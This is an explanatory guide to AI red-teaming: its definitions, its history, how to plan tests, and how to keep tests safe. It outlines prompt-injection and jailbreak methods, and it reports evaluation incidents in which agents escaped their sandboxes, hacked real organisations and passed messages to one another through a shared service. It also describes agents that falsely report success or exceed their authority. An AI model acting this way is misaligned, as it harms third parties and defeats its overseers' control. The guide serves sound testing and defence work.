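# Red-teaming AI systems: testing for failure, misuse, attack and harm in normal use

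## What AI red-teaming is, how it differs from embarrassing a system, and its four questions

AI red-teaming is planned testing in which people or programs look for ways an AI system could cause harm, so that someone can prevent it. The testers may pose as criminals or as ordinary customers. They record what goes wrong and under what conditions, then give the record to whoever can change the system. AI companies red-team their products before release, governments have written the practice into policy, and consultants sell it as a service. There is still no settled definition of what counts as red-teaming.

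An online shop's help chat can illustrate four common terms. The *model* is the trained network that turns a message into a reply. The shop rents one from an AI company. The *system* is the model plus everything the shop has added to it: instructions about tone and refund policy, filters, the order database and the chat window. The shop is the *operator*, the organisation that offers the system to users. A system that can also act through tools, for instance by issuing a refund or e-mailing a courier, is an *agent*.

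A *safeguard* is anything that is there to prevent harm. The model's training to refuse certain requests is a safeguard, and so is a rule that an employee must approve any refund above £50. A *jailbreak* is input that gets a model to do what its safeguards should prevent: a customer asks for something forbidden, gets a refusal, asks again with the request dressed up as a scene in a novel, and gets an answer. A *threat model* states who might cause which harm, by what means and with what access. One threat model for the shop would be a customer with an ordinary account and no technical skill who lies to the chat to get money back for a parcel that did arrive. (The phrase comes from computer security, and the "model" in it has nothing to do with AI.)

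### From war games to language models

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the "red" in red-teaming to Kriegsspiel, a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for Prussia and red pieces for the enemy. During the Cold War, the RAND Corporation ran simulations for the US government in which red stood for the Soviet Union. The US military formally used the term "red team" as early as the 1960s, according to *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024).

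Intelligence failures later widened the red team's job. After the Yom Kippur War of 1973, in which Israeli analysts had misread Arab troop movements, Israeli intelligence set up a unit to argue against the prevailing view. The US Army created a school at Fort Leavenworth to teach officers to challenge the assumptions in their own side's plans. Military red-teaming therefore came to include two different activities, playing the enemy and doubting one's own side, and both have influenced how people define AI red-teaming.

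Computer security mostly adopted the practice of playing the enemy. In the 1980s the US National Security Agency had independent evaluators act as attackers against classified systems. According to CSET (2025), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, the present-day version is relatively mature and well understood, and involves people with hacking skills trying to gain unauthorised access to a particular physical or digital target.

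Red-teaming of machine learning began before the chatbots that made it famous. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) says Microsoft set up its AI Red Team in 2018 to look for conventional security holes and for inputs that fool classifiers. *What is Red Teaming?*, by the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, describes several early exercises on large language models. In August 2022 OpenAI began recruiting outside experts, eventually 41, to probe GPT-4. Their fields ranged from chemistry and nuclear risk to education. Google DeepMind had one language model write hundreds of thousands of test questions for another.

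Microsoft's testing of the same GPT-4 shows why the distinction between model and system matters. More than 20 of its specialists first explored the raw model, without Microsoft's safeguards. More than 50 then tested Bing Chat, the search assistant the company was building on GPT-4, with safeguards in place. The Bing Chat testers started from a list of risks already found in the raw model, and they still found new ones.

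In 2023 the hacking conference DEF CON hosted what Majumdar and colleagues call the largest AI red-teaming exercise up to then. The practice has since acquired some features of a profession. The *GenAI Red Teaming Manual Version 1.0* (2026), from the software security non-profit OWASP, sets out eight phases from planning to remediation. Siva Kumar (2026), in *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming*, presents an alliance through which Microsoft brings in universities and regional experts. But *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) cites a finding that red-teaming of generative AI remains fragmented and lacks standard methods, unlike red-teaming in cybersecurity.

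### Three definitions

Most people in the field have met the legal definition of AI red-teaming in President Biden's *Executive Order 14110* (2023), in the Federal Register, which calls it "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". The order added that dedicated teams usually do this work using adversarial methods, often in a controlled environment and in collaboration with developers. Its examples of flaws include discriminatory outputs, unforeseen behaviour and risks from misuse.

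The words "often" and "most often" broaden the definition in that text. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy pointed out that the definition extends well beyond security and does not require an attack. Feffer and colleagues criticized the order for mentioning red-teaming eight times without specifying which risks testers should look for, who should take part, or what should happen to the results.

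The Trump administration's *Executive Order 14148* revoked the order containing this definition on 20 January 2025, so the definition no longer has force. Majumdar and colleagues still follow its wording almost phrase by phrase in their working definition of current practice. A later order, 14409, moved US policy to a voluntary framework. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* notes that companies that join the framework may face more probing questions about their red-teaming results.

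Bullwinkel and colleagues draw their definition from practice at Microsoft and describe each test by five components: the *system*, the *actor* whom the tester imitates, the *tactics and techniques* the tester uses, the *weakness* that lets them succeed, and the *impact* on someone. The actor can be a scammer or a typical chatbot user who means no harm and runs into a failure by accident. Two operations needed no adversary. In one, testers played people in distress to see how a chatbot would respond to grief or talk of self-harm. In the other, they asked an image generator for office scenes with "a secretary" and "a boss" without stating anyone's gender, produced 50 images per prompt and labelled the genders by hand.

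Bullwinkel and colleagues go further and write that harmful content that reaches an innocent user is probably worse than the same content deliberately extracted by someone else. That seems right, since the innocent user did not go looking for it. But this view puts Microsoft's use of the term "red-teaming" at odds with much of the field. Participants in a December 2024 CSET workshop generally agreed that red-teaming involves adversarial methods, though CSET records dissent in a footnote.

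Majumdar and colleagues see red-teaming as a critical-thinking exercise in which people question whether their own side's proposed solution suits the problem and will hold up. They say managers, lawyers and risk staff should take part as well as engineers. In their view, the work should start before there is anything to test, with questions such as whether the problem needs AI at all, and continue through design, data, development, deployment and maintenance until the organisation retires the system. Testing the model is a small part of this work. Red-teamers can also challenge the organisation's incentives and oversight.

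A tester who works from the executive order's definition finds that the shop's help chat gives wrong refund advice and reports a flaw. A Microsoft-style tester plays both a cheat and a confused pensioner, then identifies the weakness that caused each bad result and the impact that result could have. A team that follows Majumdar and colleagues asks, before anyone has built the chat, why the shop wants a machine to decide on refunds and who will read the complaints.

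If red-teaming is defined so widely that it covers every decision from first idea to retirement, it becomes hard to distinguish from good management, and even harder to say when a team has finished. Majumdar and colleagues do not report trying their proposal on a real project, whereas Bullwinkel and colleagues draw on more than 80 operations, though theirs is a company's account of its own work. Microsoft's set of actors is more useful for planning a test. The wider view remains valuable as a reminder that the cause of a failure, and its fix, may lie outside the model.

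### Embarrassing a system and red-teaming it

Anyone with an account can get a chatbot to produce something awful and post the screenshot. To an outsider, this looks a lot like red-teaming, and the inputs may even be identical.

The aim differs, however, and most of the other differences follow from it. Someone who wants to embarrass a company needs only one bad output, and if it took 200 attempts to get, they can discard the other 199 replies. A red team needs all 200 to measure how often the failure occurs. It also needs to know who could be harmed in real use and what the operator should change.

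Testers can learn none of this from a single output. Bullwinkel and colleagues list three problems that remain after a prompt has drawn a harmful response. Testers do not know how likely that prompt, or one like it, is to draw another, because a model's output varies from run to run. They have little idea why the prompt worked, so they cannot say what else would work. They may also disagree about whether the response is harmful until someone has written a policy detailed enough to decide. An ordinary software vulnerability is usually easier to assess on all three points.

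Anthropic makes the same point about severe harms in its contribution to the Frontier Model Forum paper. A model adds to a national-security risk only if it gives precise and reliable information across a series of tasks, so one alarming answer is not enough. Anthropic therefore began by having specialists define the threats, the obstacles a malicious person would have to overcome, and the tasks that would show whether the model could help. Experts then probed the model, spending more than 150 hours on biological risks alone, and their findings went into tests that others could repeat.

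Majumdar and colleagues want a red team to ask what the organisation did, or failed to do, that could lead to failure in real conditions, and they want people to be able to answer without fear of blame. They reject outright the idea that the team should collect as many clever "gotcha" flags as it can. (In hacking contests, a flag is the token that proves a break-in.)

Looking for striking outputs also distorts what gets tested. Feffer and colleagues found that testers with little time kept returning to the same kind of harm because it was easy to produce, and neglected harder ones. The research they surveyed was similarly skewed. Of 104 papers, 69 dealt only with what they call dissentive risks, where people disagree about whether an output is harmful, as with violent imagery. Another 19 dealt only with outputs that nobody would defend, such as leaked private data. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical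 Practice* (2026) likewise finds that the practice favours risks that are easy to measure, that regulators ask about, or that have caused public controversy.

One result of this emphasis is false refusal, in which a model turns down a legitimate request. Feffer and colleagues cite research in which models declined to explain how to buy a can of Coke. One weakness in their argument is that disagreement about the exact boundary of hate speech doesn't show that hate speech is a minor harm or that testers spend too long on it. Still, a team that focuses on shocking outputs that are easy to produce will neglect less conspicuous harms, and an operator who fixes every output that appears in a screenshot may end up with a worse product.

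Embarrassing outputs can still be useful, because some expose a real weakness. Microsoft's testers found that an image-reading model usually refused typed requests for illegal content but often complied when the same request appeared as text laid over a picture. A screenshot would have embarrassed the developer, but it would also have revealed a gap in the safety training. Feffer and colleagues describe researchers who got ChatGPT to reveal pieces of its training data. OpenAI made the attack less likely to succeed only after the researchers published, 90 days after they first told the company. Ninety days is a customary waiting period in security research, so the timing does not prove that publicity forced the repair, though it suggests that publicity did no harm.

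A red team should treat a striking output as a lead to investigate. Its work is then to repeat the request, vary it, work out who would run into the problem, and find the cause.

Buyers of red-teaming services have to make the same distinction. Help Net Security's *Picking an AI red teaming vendor is getting harder* (2026) summarises OWASP's criteria for telling vendors apart. Warning signs include stock jailbreaks passed off as original work and claims of complete coverage. Good vendors produce reproducible results, have a human verify the serious ones, and connect each technical failure to a consequence for the business.

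### The four questions

A red team cannot look for every harm at once, and different harms call for different testers. It helps to sort harms by who intends them, if anyone does, and by whether the system is working as its designers intended.

| Question | Who intends harm? | Does the system work as designed? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| How does the system fail when nobody provokes it? | Nobody | No | The help chat invents a returns deadline and a customer loses her money |
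| How can its user misuse it? | The user, against other people | Mostly: it does what the user asks, though a safeguard may have failed | A fraudster has a chatbot write letters that pose as a bank |
| How can someone turn it against its user or owner? | An attacker, against the user or the operator | No: it serves the wrong person | Hidden text in an e-mail makes an assistant forward its owner's files |
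| Whom does it harm when it works as intended? | Nobody | Yes | The help chat replaces the phone line, and customers who cannot type have no way to complain |

These four questions are a sorting aid, not an official standard. Microsoft, for example, uses only two categories of impact, security (such as stolen data) and safety (harmful content). The drawback is that the safety category combines people who worked to get a harmful answer with people who got one by accident. Testing for accidental harm requires realistic, ordinary conversations, and a clever attacker is the wrong person to write them.

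Some cases, such as the image generator's pictures of secretaries, could fall under either of two questions. If the developer meant the system to depict people evenly and the images are lopsided, the system has failed unprovoked. If the developer meant it only to reproduce the patterns in its training pictures, it works as intended and the harm arises in normal use. The images are the same either way, so the testers have to find out what the developer intended.

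Jailbreaks cause the most confusion because the word names a technique, while the table sorts cases by harm. A user who jailbreaks a chatbot to get instructions for a weapon is misusing it. Although a safeguard has failed, the user got the help he wanted, and the people at risk are outside the conversation. If a customer uses the same trick on a shop's help chat to get a refund he is not owed, the shop loses the money, so this is an attack on the operator, even though the attacker is also the user.

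The label matters because it determines what the testers do next. For the weapon instructions, they need an expert to judge whether the instructions would work and whether they add anything to what a search engine would find. For the refund, they need to know how much money the agent can pay out before a human checks. The easiest fix may be to lower that limit and leave the model unchanged.

Manipulating an AI system is also different from manipulating a person. Bullwinkel and colleagues give an example of the first, in which a scammer sends an e-mail with hidden instructions to someone whose AI assistant summarises the inbox. The assistant follows the instructions and includes a malicious link in its summary. This is prompt injection, and it works because language models often fail to distinguish their operator's instructions from the material they are reading. The recipient may still have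 to click the link, but the scammer deceived the assistant first.

In the other example the scammer is the user. Microsoft's testers got a language model to take part in a scam by telling it that nobody would be hurt. They gave it a list of persuasion tactics and connected it to speech-to-text and text-to-speech software, so that the system could hold a spoken conversation with a victim. The testers did manipulate the model at the start, but the harm comes later, from what it says to a person. The two examples need different defences, because eliminating prompt injection would not prevent this scam and teaching every customer to recognise a scam call would not stop the poisoned e-mail. Bullwinkel and colleagues present the system as a proof of concept and give no figure for how many people it would fool.

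### Benchmarks, penetration tests and audits

People often confuse red-teaming with three related practices. One is the *benchmark*, which gives many models the same fixed questions so that their scores can be compared. Red teams can adapt their tests to the system they are testing, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) counts as their main advantage. They can also find kinds of harm that no benchmark covers yet.

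Automation has blurred this boundary. In a typical automated set-up, one model attacks a second, and a third judges whether each output counts as a violation. The set-up can run thousands of prompts and report a percentage, much as a benchmark does. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) notes this blurring and how broad the term "AI red teaming" has become as a result.

In a *penetration test*, experts look for vulnerabilities in a computer system. Red-teaming starts by working out who the adversary is and what they want. SC Media's *AI Red Teamings versus traditional Application Security testing* also observes that penetration testers can usually assume the same input will give the same output twice, but nobody can assume this with a language model.

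An *audit* checks a product or an organisation against criteria set in advance. Feffer and colleagues repeat a warning from the older security literature that red-teaming is not an audit, and that people who mistake it for one may share less about the weaknesses they know of.

### The charge of "security theater"

Feffer and colleagues have applied to AI red-teaming the term "security theater", which describes measures that make people feel safer without making them safer. They examined six publicly reported exercises from the field's early years, including those on GPT-4, Bing Chat and Gopher. The goals were often vague. Only half of the public reports included specific examples of the harmful behaviour found, and none included the full costs. Every exercise turned up problems, but none led to a decision to withhold the model, and it was often hard to tell from the published accounts whether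 anyone had dealt with the problems adequately.

Feffer and colleagues direct the charge only at the use of red-teaming as a catch-all answer to regulators' worries. They say that companies may well be using the technique effectively in private, which they could not check because they worked from public documents. They also report that in each of the six cases red-teaming revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed, which is hard to reconcile with the view that red-teaming is entirely for show.

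The charge is serious because red-teamers promise so much. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) infers from existing practice that they chiefly aim for a comprehensive view of a system's "harm surface". No exercise achieves that. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that finding no risks does not mean the risks are low, and it lists factors that can affect the result: who is on the team, their instructions, how many rounds of attack they make, and which tools the model can use.

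CSET responds by claiming less for red-teaming. A red team can prove that a weakness exists but never that none does, so its results show only what happened under particular conditions. People are mistaken when they take "we red-teamed this model for safety" as a guarantee. On this view, the exercise is useful as long as its organisers state its scope. This seems to answer the objection that red-teaming is theatre, because the objection applies to the guarantee rather than to the testing.

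A customer learns almost nothing from the shop's statement that "we red-teamed our help chat." It would be more useful for the shop to report that six testers with ordinary accounts spent two weeks trying to get refunds they were not owed, in English, on the version released in March with all filters on. The shop would add that they succeeded in 9 of 400 attempts, and that nobody tested other languages or how the chat responds to people in distress. These figures are invented, but a reader could act on a statement like this, if only by asking about the other languages. Feffer and colleagues offer a bank of questions to help teams write one.

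Majumdar and colleagues add that somebody has to track the problems testers find, decide which matter most, fix them, and check that the fixes have not caused new ones. Without this follow-up, they write, red-teaming is "merely a performative exercise", even if its scope is well chosen and openly stated.

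## Planning the exercise

The early choices in a red-team plan limit the later ones. Planners need to know exactly which system they are testing before they can list the harms it might cause, and those harms determine whom the testers should imitate and what access they need.

A hypothetical travel company has built an agent on a model it rents from an AI company. The agent reads a customer's email to find travel plans, searches the web, books trips with the customer's stored card, and issues refunds of up to £300 without an employee's approval.

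### Which version, in which configuration

The plan should specify what "the travel agent" includes by recording the model's version and date, the company's instructions to it, the tools it can use, the filters and the £300 limit. A change to any of these can change the result.

The set-up in which a model is tested can greatly affect the results. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment. OpenAI then measured how readily a model would attack computers outside its task while working on hard security exercises. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the rate could fall more than 100-fold when the model ran with the instructions and the *harness* (the software that connects a model to its tools) that customers get. OpenAI calls these experiments preliminary in its technical report on the incident. Even so, neither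 a customer concerned with the product nor OpenAI's security staff concerned with the research set-up would have learned much from a test of the other set-up.

The company also has to choose between testing the bare model, the finished product, or both. The bare model can't issue refunds, so testing it can't reveal that the agent sometimes pays the same refund twice. An attack that works on the bare model may fail against the product because a filter catches it. Some weaknesses have nothing to do with the model, so testing the model alone would miss them. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe a video-processing application with an outdated software component that let an attacker reach internal resources by uploading a specially made video file.

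Testing only the finished product has the opposite fault. If the travel company's filter blocks every malicious e-mail the testers send, they don't learn what the agent would do with one that got through.

*OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes the tradeoffs of testing at each stage of development. Testing a model without safeguards shows developers its underlying risk early enough to influence training. But testers may underestimate such a model because it is often awkward to use, and later training can make their results obsolete. The full set of safeguards, including the monitoring that catches abusive accounts, is in place only after release, when the public is already using the product.

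The travel company can measure how much its own filters contribute by running the same tests with them on and then off. It can't do this for the safety training, because it can't remove that from a rented model.

Testers can send thousands of messages automatically through a programming interface. Testing through the customer app is slower, but customers will use the app, and it may have faults of its own, such as a confirmation button that people press without reading.

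### Starting from the harm

Impact comes last in Microsoft's scheme of system, actor, techniques, weakness and impact, but Bullwinkel and colleagues recommend starting with it when planning and working backwards to the ways someone could cause it. They think this is more likely to produce useful findings than starting from a list of attacks.

For the travel company, one serious impact would be that a customer's money goes to a stranger. The agent moves money when it issues a refund or pays for a booking, and it might do either because the customer asked or because of something it read in an e-mail or on a web page. Anyone who knows the customer's address can send an e-mail. So one actor to imitate is a stranger with no account, the technique is to hide instructions in a message, and the suspected weakness is that the agent will change where a refund goes without checking with the customer.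 A team that started from a collection of jailbreaks would probably have spent its time testing the chat window, which this attacker doesn't use.

At this stage the weakness is only a guess. The test may show that the agent ignores the e-mail but follows the same instructions on a hotel's web page, or that the attack needs two weaknesses at once. In one Microsoft operation, the testers extracted private user data by finding out which internal functions the system had, inserting instructions to write a program that used them, and then running the program.

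Bullwinkel and colleagues decide which impacts to focus on by asking what the system can do and where people will use it. A small model that can't read encoded text isn't vulnerable to encoded instructions, so testing it for them wastes time. More capable models may be easier to attack in some respects, because a model that follows instructions well may also follow malicious ones. The same model poses a far greater risk when it summarises patient records than when it helps someone write fiction.

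Ahmad and colleagues suggest attaching a short hypothesis to each area of testing: "risks of what, to whom, posed by whom or what?" Testers can easily forget the "to whom" when the person affected isn't a customer. For example, the travel agent could harm a hotel clerk who receives its messages or a woman whose former partner uses it to find her.

### Time, violations and when to stop

Bullwinkel and colleagues borrow a principle from computer security that is useful for setting a budget. No system is unbreakable, so the aim is to make an attack cost more than the attacker would gain. A thief who needed two weeks of work to get one £300 refund would probably give up. But if the same trick worked on a thousand accounts, the two weeks would be worthwhile, and testers should have at least that long. Planners should estimate an attacker's total possible gain before deciding how many days of testing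 to pay for. Testers should try simple techniques first, because real attackers mostly use them.

The plan also needs a rule for what counts as a violation. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes an early experiment at Anthropic that had no such rule. The researchers collected 38,961 attacks on language models from 324 crowdworkers, people who do small paid tasks online. They asked the workers to make an AI assistant "behave badly" and deliberately left "harmful" undefined. Each worker then rated their own success from 0 to 4.

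Three reviewers later rated a sample of 1,000 of these conversations. Agreement among the reviewers and the original attacker was only 0.32, on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. It rose to 0.49 when the researchers reduced the ratings to yes or no, and to 0.55 at best when they also left out the attacker's rating. A yes-or-no question and an independent judge both help, but people will still often disagree if nobody has told them what to look for.

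Who can judge a system's replies depends on the subject. Microsoft's testers found that a language model can judge simple matters, such as whether a reply contains hate speech. It is less reliable on medicine, cybersecurity or weapons, so the testers turned to specialists for those subjects.

Rules written in advance won't cover everything. OpenAI's outside testers found that its model GPT-4o, when speaking, would sometimes imitate the user's voice. A team that recorded only violations of existing rules might have ignored this. It makes sense to reserve some hours for free exploration and to name someone who will decide what to do about results that no rule covers.

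Ahmad and colleagues list the steps of a red-teaming campaign, from choosing testers to turning the results into repeatable tests, but they don't include a rule for when to stop. Many exercises presumably end when the budget runs out. It's better to fix the number of attempts beforehand, because testers who stop as soon as they succeed, or carry on until they do, will give a misleading picture of how often the attack works. The one exception should be when the company already knows enough to start a repair. If eight of the first twenty malicious e-mails redirect a refund, for example, the testers should report it at once and move on to something else.

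### Four objectives for the travel agent

The table gives one objective for each of the four questions. In the last row, the agent follows company policy, which is to offer a voucher for a cancelled flight and to mention cash only if the customer asks.

| Question | Objective | Actor | Access | What counts as a violation | Attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| How does it fail when nobody provokes it? | Find out whether it books the wrong trip | A customer with an ordinary request | Customer app, test mailbox, test card | It pays for a trip whose date, place, traveller or price differs from the request, without asking first | 60 requests, 10 times each |
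| How can its user misuse it? | Find out whether it will help track someone down | A customer looking for a former partner who has cut off contact | Customer app | It names the person's hotel or dates of stay, or writes to a hotel under a false pretext | 30 conversations, 10 times each |
| How can someone turn it against its user or owner? | Find out whether an outsider can redirect a refund | A stranger who knows the customer's e-mail address | Can only send e-mail to the test mailbox | It starts a refund, or changes where one goes, because of the stranger's e-mail | 40 e-mails, 10 times each |
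| Whom does it harm when it works as intended? | Find out who loses money under the voucher policy | Customers entitled to cash, half of whom write poor English | Customer app | The customer accepts a voucher without learning that cash was available | 200 pairs of conversations |

The numbers are illustrative. A company needs more repetitions to detect rarer failures.

In the first row, the words "without asking first" matter because customers are often vague. If someone asks for "a flight to Birmingham", a good agent asks whether they mean England or Alabama. In the second row, the former partner is an invented person, and the testers have planted traces of them on their own web pages. The testers should also include some innocent requests, such as one from a customer who has a friend's hotel confirmation and wants to book the same hotel, to see whether the agent refuses those as well.

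For the refund attack, the judge should look at the record of what the agent did with its tools, because the agent's reply to the customer might be an ordinary summary of the day's e-mail even if the attack succeeded.

In the voucher test, the two customers in each pair have the same claim, but one writes fluent English and the other doesn't. If both groups miss out on cash equally often, the policy is bad for everyone. If the less fluent group misses out more often, the company also learns that the policy harms those customers more. Either way, the company needs to change the policy, which the engineers can't do alone.

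### Who should do the testing

Employees know the system and can start testing before outsiders have access. They can also handle material that the company can't share for legal or commercial reasons. Ahmad and colleagues suggest using them early, to give outside testers initial observations to work from. But employees have often absorbed the designers' assumptions, and they may want the release to go ahead.

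Outside experts bring independence and knowledge the company lacks. At OpenAI they included scientists who judged how well a model could write biological experiment protocols. Outsiders also found that certain indirect visual descriptions got past the safeguards against sexual images in DALL-E, OpenAI's image generator, and the company strengthened those safeguards before release. The drawbacks are cost and fairness. Ahmad and colleagues point out that early access may give testers a head start on rivals in their own research or business. Outside testers whom the company hasn't hired may also need legal protection.

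The expertise a red team needs includes knowledge of languages and cultures. Microsoft tested its Phi-3.5 models in Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and English, and found that English-only safety training carried over surprisingly well to the other three languages. Bullwinkel and colleagues don't know whether that holds for languages with less training data. They add that translating a test isn't enough where people disagree about what is harmful.

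Crowdworkers can produce many attacks, but the number of attacks is a poor guide to how varied they are. In Ganguli and colleagues' experiment, about 50 of the workers made roughly 80% of the attacks. Most workers earned between $7.50 and $9.50 for each set of five conversations, regardless of how good their attacks were. This rewarded speed, and some workers saved time by reusing a template and changing only a word or two.

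The crowdworkers' attacks left large gaps. Although the models' training data included computer code, the researchers saw no attacks that asked for harmful programs. In informal tests, Anthropic's own staff succeeded by asking the model to play a malevolent character, a type of attack missing from the dataset. Ganguli and colleagues were also unsure whether workers who got bomb-making instructions could tell if the instructions would work. Crowdworkers still suit tests that need many ordinary people, as do exercises open to the public, but planners who want varied attacks have to pay for that variety.

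Automated attackers are the cheapest way to make a large number of attempts. In *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*, Mulla, Dawson and colleagues (2025) compared automated and manual attacks on a platform run by their company, Dreadnode. Over 13 months, 1,674 users made 214,271 attempts at 30 challenges, such as getting a chatbot to reveal a secret. Users who automated at least part of their work on a challenge eventually solved it 69.5% of the time, compared with 47.6% for those who worked only by hand.

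This is weaker evidence for automation than it looks. Automated sessions averaged 473 attempts and manual ones 8. The researchers also classified any session with more than 1,000 requests as automated and, at the first stage of sorting, any with 10 or fewer as manual, so they were partly comparing many attempts with few. Users also chose their own methods. They tended to automate the harder challenges, which would lower automation's success rate, but people who write a program are probably more skilled or determined than those who don't, which would raise it.

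Mulla and colleagues conclude that it may be best for people to find a promising idea and for programs to try variations on it. That is plausible, but their data don't show it. Users who mixed the two methods solved 63.1% of their challenges, while those who only automated solved 76.9%. Mulla and colleagues also report that people who succeeded by hand were 5.2 times faster, but the median times, 1.5 minutes by hand and 11.6 minutes with automation, differ by a factor of nearly eight.

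It is hard to compare the speed of AI agents and people. In *AIRTBench* (2025), AI agents took minutes to solve challenges that took people many hours on average, but every agent failed two of the challenges that took people longest. Those agents ran on models from 2025 or earlier, so the two failures may not be good evidence about current models. If the human hours include nights and weekends, as they do in Mulla and colleagues' data, the gap in working time is much smaller.

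*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) identifies two further problems. Open contests attract many beginners, so the average human score understates what a skilled attacker can do. An attempt by a person also costs far more than one by a program, so success per attempt is a misleading measure. A company choosing between human and automated testing would do better to compare how many distinct weaknesses each finds for the same money.

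The travel company needs a mixture of people and automated tools. Its staff can write the booking requests, and a program can run them. For the refund attack, it should hire a security specialist to devise the e-mails and use an automated attacker to vary them. Someone who works with victims of stalking should judge the second test, since details that look harmless to an engineer may be enough for a stalker to find someone. For the voucher test, it should recruit people who have difficulty writing English, because fluent employees are bad at imitating them.

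### Looking after the testers

Testers may spend weeks reading abuse, descriptions of violence or conversations about suicide, and some have to write such material themselves. Ahmad and colleagues warn that this can cause psychological harm, especially to members of marginalised groups, who may be reading attacks on people like themselves. They recommend informed consent, fair pay and access to mental-health support. Bullwinkel and colleagues add that testers must be able to step away when they need to.

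Ganguli and colleagues used several of these protections. The instructions warned people about the content and encouraged them to choose topics they could tolerate. Reviewers, who had to read conversations they hadn't started, could see a short preview of each conversation and skip the rest of it. They could also talk to one another and to the researchers in a shared chat channel.

In surveys, the participants mostly reported positive feelings, and many said they enjoyed the work. But the reviewers' survey was optional and was given only after they had completed ten tasks, so it would not include anyone who had left in distress before then. The experiment also dealt only with text, so people testing an image or video generator may feel differently.

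A program can reduce reviewers' exposure to disturbing material by sorting the outputs and passing on only those that need a human decision. But a larger share of what reviewers then see is the worst material, so they need shorter shifts and a manager who doesn't treat skipping an item as poor performance.

### Keeping the test from causing harm

A careless test of the travel agent could charge a real card, fill a real hotel with fake bookings or send a stranger's details to the wrong person. The company should also restrict who can read the results, because, as Ahmad and colleagues note, a newly discovered jailbreak can help criminals if it leaks.

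In 2026 two leading AI companies disclosed that agents under evaluation had reached real organisations. In both cases the testers had switched off safeguards to measure what the models could do. That is a legitimate reason to switch them off, but the test environment then has to prevent the harm that the safeguards would have prevented.

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of exercises in which an agent has to find and exploit flaws in software. The agents had no direct connection to the internet, but they could reach a shared internal service that supplied software packages, and that service could reach the internet. Agents used it to get online and, between 11 and 13 July, compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face is a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity only on 19 July and linked it to Hugging Face the next day.

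The shared service was one fault among several. OpenAI had software that reads a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, but it wasn't running on these evaluations. The exercises themselves made matters worse, because no OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and agents that couldn't find a legitimate solution kept looking for other ways to get the answer. The agents used the package service to leave messages for one another, and 93% of the tasks they discussed there during the incident were among those 198.

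People also had chances to intervene. An internal team saw forbidden internet access in late May. On 27 June a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run, and the people on call advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July responders found that someone had gained administrator-level control of the package service. They rebuilt the service, and the cybersecurity evaluations resumed on 7 July. OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warning signs, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

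OpenAI has since required high-risk tests to run on isolated virtual machines behind two independent layers of network control, with no route to the internet through other services. It now monitors the reasoning of its more capable models whenever they use tools in training or evaluation. The most serious alerts page staff at any hour, and OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The company is also training models to stop or ask for help when a task is impossible.

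OpenAI says that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. But the company has since tuned its monitors to the kinds of behaviour seen in the incident, so this does not show that they would catch something new. Outside scrutiny was also limited, because OpenAI asked two independent research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That period leaves out the warnings in May and June.

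Anthropic's case, which it disclosed on 30 July, began with a simpler mistake. It had told its models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding with its evaluation partner, Irregular, had left the connection live (Tarre, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude models accessed real systems in tests*). Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs in which a model might have got online and found six in which models had gained access to the systems of three real organisations. That is about one run in 23,500, a rate that would look negligible in most test reports.

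The earliest of these incidents happened in April, and two of the organisations told Anthropic they hadn't noticed anything, according to PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*. Anthropic began its review on 23 July and stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations the same day, when it saw signs that a model might have reached the internet. It informed Irregular and the three organisations on 27 July.

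The travel company's agent is far less dangerous than a model set to break into computers, but the same precautions apply on a smaller scale. The company should give the agent test cards, mailboxes created for the test and a saved copy of the web pages it needs. Any hotel addresses it writes to should belong to the testers. Before the first run, an engineer should try to connect to outside systems from inside the test environment, including through the test version of the booking system, which may still be connected to a real airline. If the company has hired a firm to build the environment, its own staff should repeat the check.

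Some of the booking requests will be impossible because the flight is full or the budget is too small, and the scoring should count "I can't do this" as a correct answer to those requests. The plan should also name a person who can stop the whole exercise without asking permission, and a deputy for the nights when the tests run unattended.

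## Testing for failures that nobody provokes

An unprovoked failure happens when the user and the task are both legitimate and the system still does something its designers did not intend. Suppose a customer asks the travel agent to move her Lisbon flight to Thursday. It books a second flight, keeps the first and tells her the change is done. Nobody lied to the agent or hid instructions in her e-mail. To find failures like this, testers recreate everyday problems, such as vague requests and broken websites.

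### What can go wrong

*Taxonomy of Failure Mode in Agentic AI Systems* (Bryan, Severi and colleagues) lists ways in which agents fail and illustrates each with an invented scenario. In one, an agent running a laboratory experiment gives a melting point that is too high, heats the material to that temperature and damages the equipment. The wrong melting point is a *false statement*, often called a hallucination. A person who got the same number from a chatbot could have checked it before using it, but the agent acted on it.

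Another agent *misreads an instruction*. A user discussing one record in a database table says "get rid of it", and the agent deletes the whole table. A third *exceeds its authority*. A manager asks for advice about an employee who is doing badly, and the agent, which has full access to the personnel system, dismisses the employee.

Agents can also *report success falsely*. If the travel agent says it has cancelled a hotel when it hasn't, the customer has no reason to check until the hotel charges her. In long tasks, *errors build up*. If the agent overlooks that a flight to Tokyo lands the next day, it books every hotel on a three-week tour for the wrong night, though each booking looks sensible beside the one before it.

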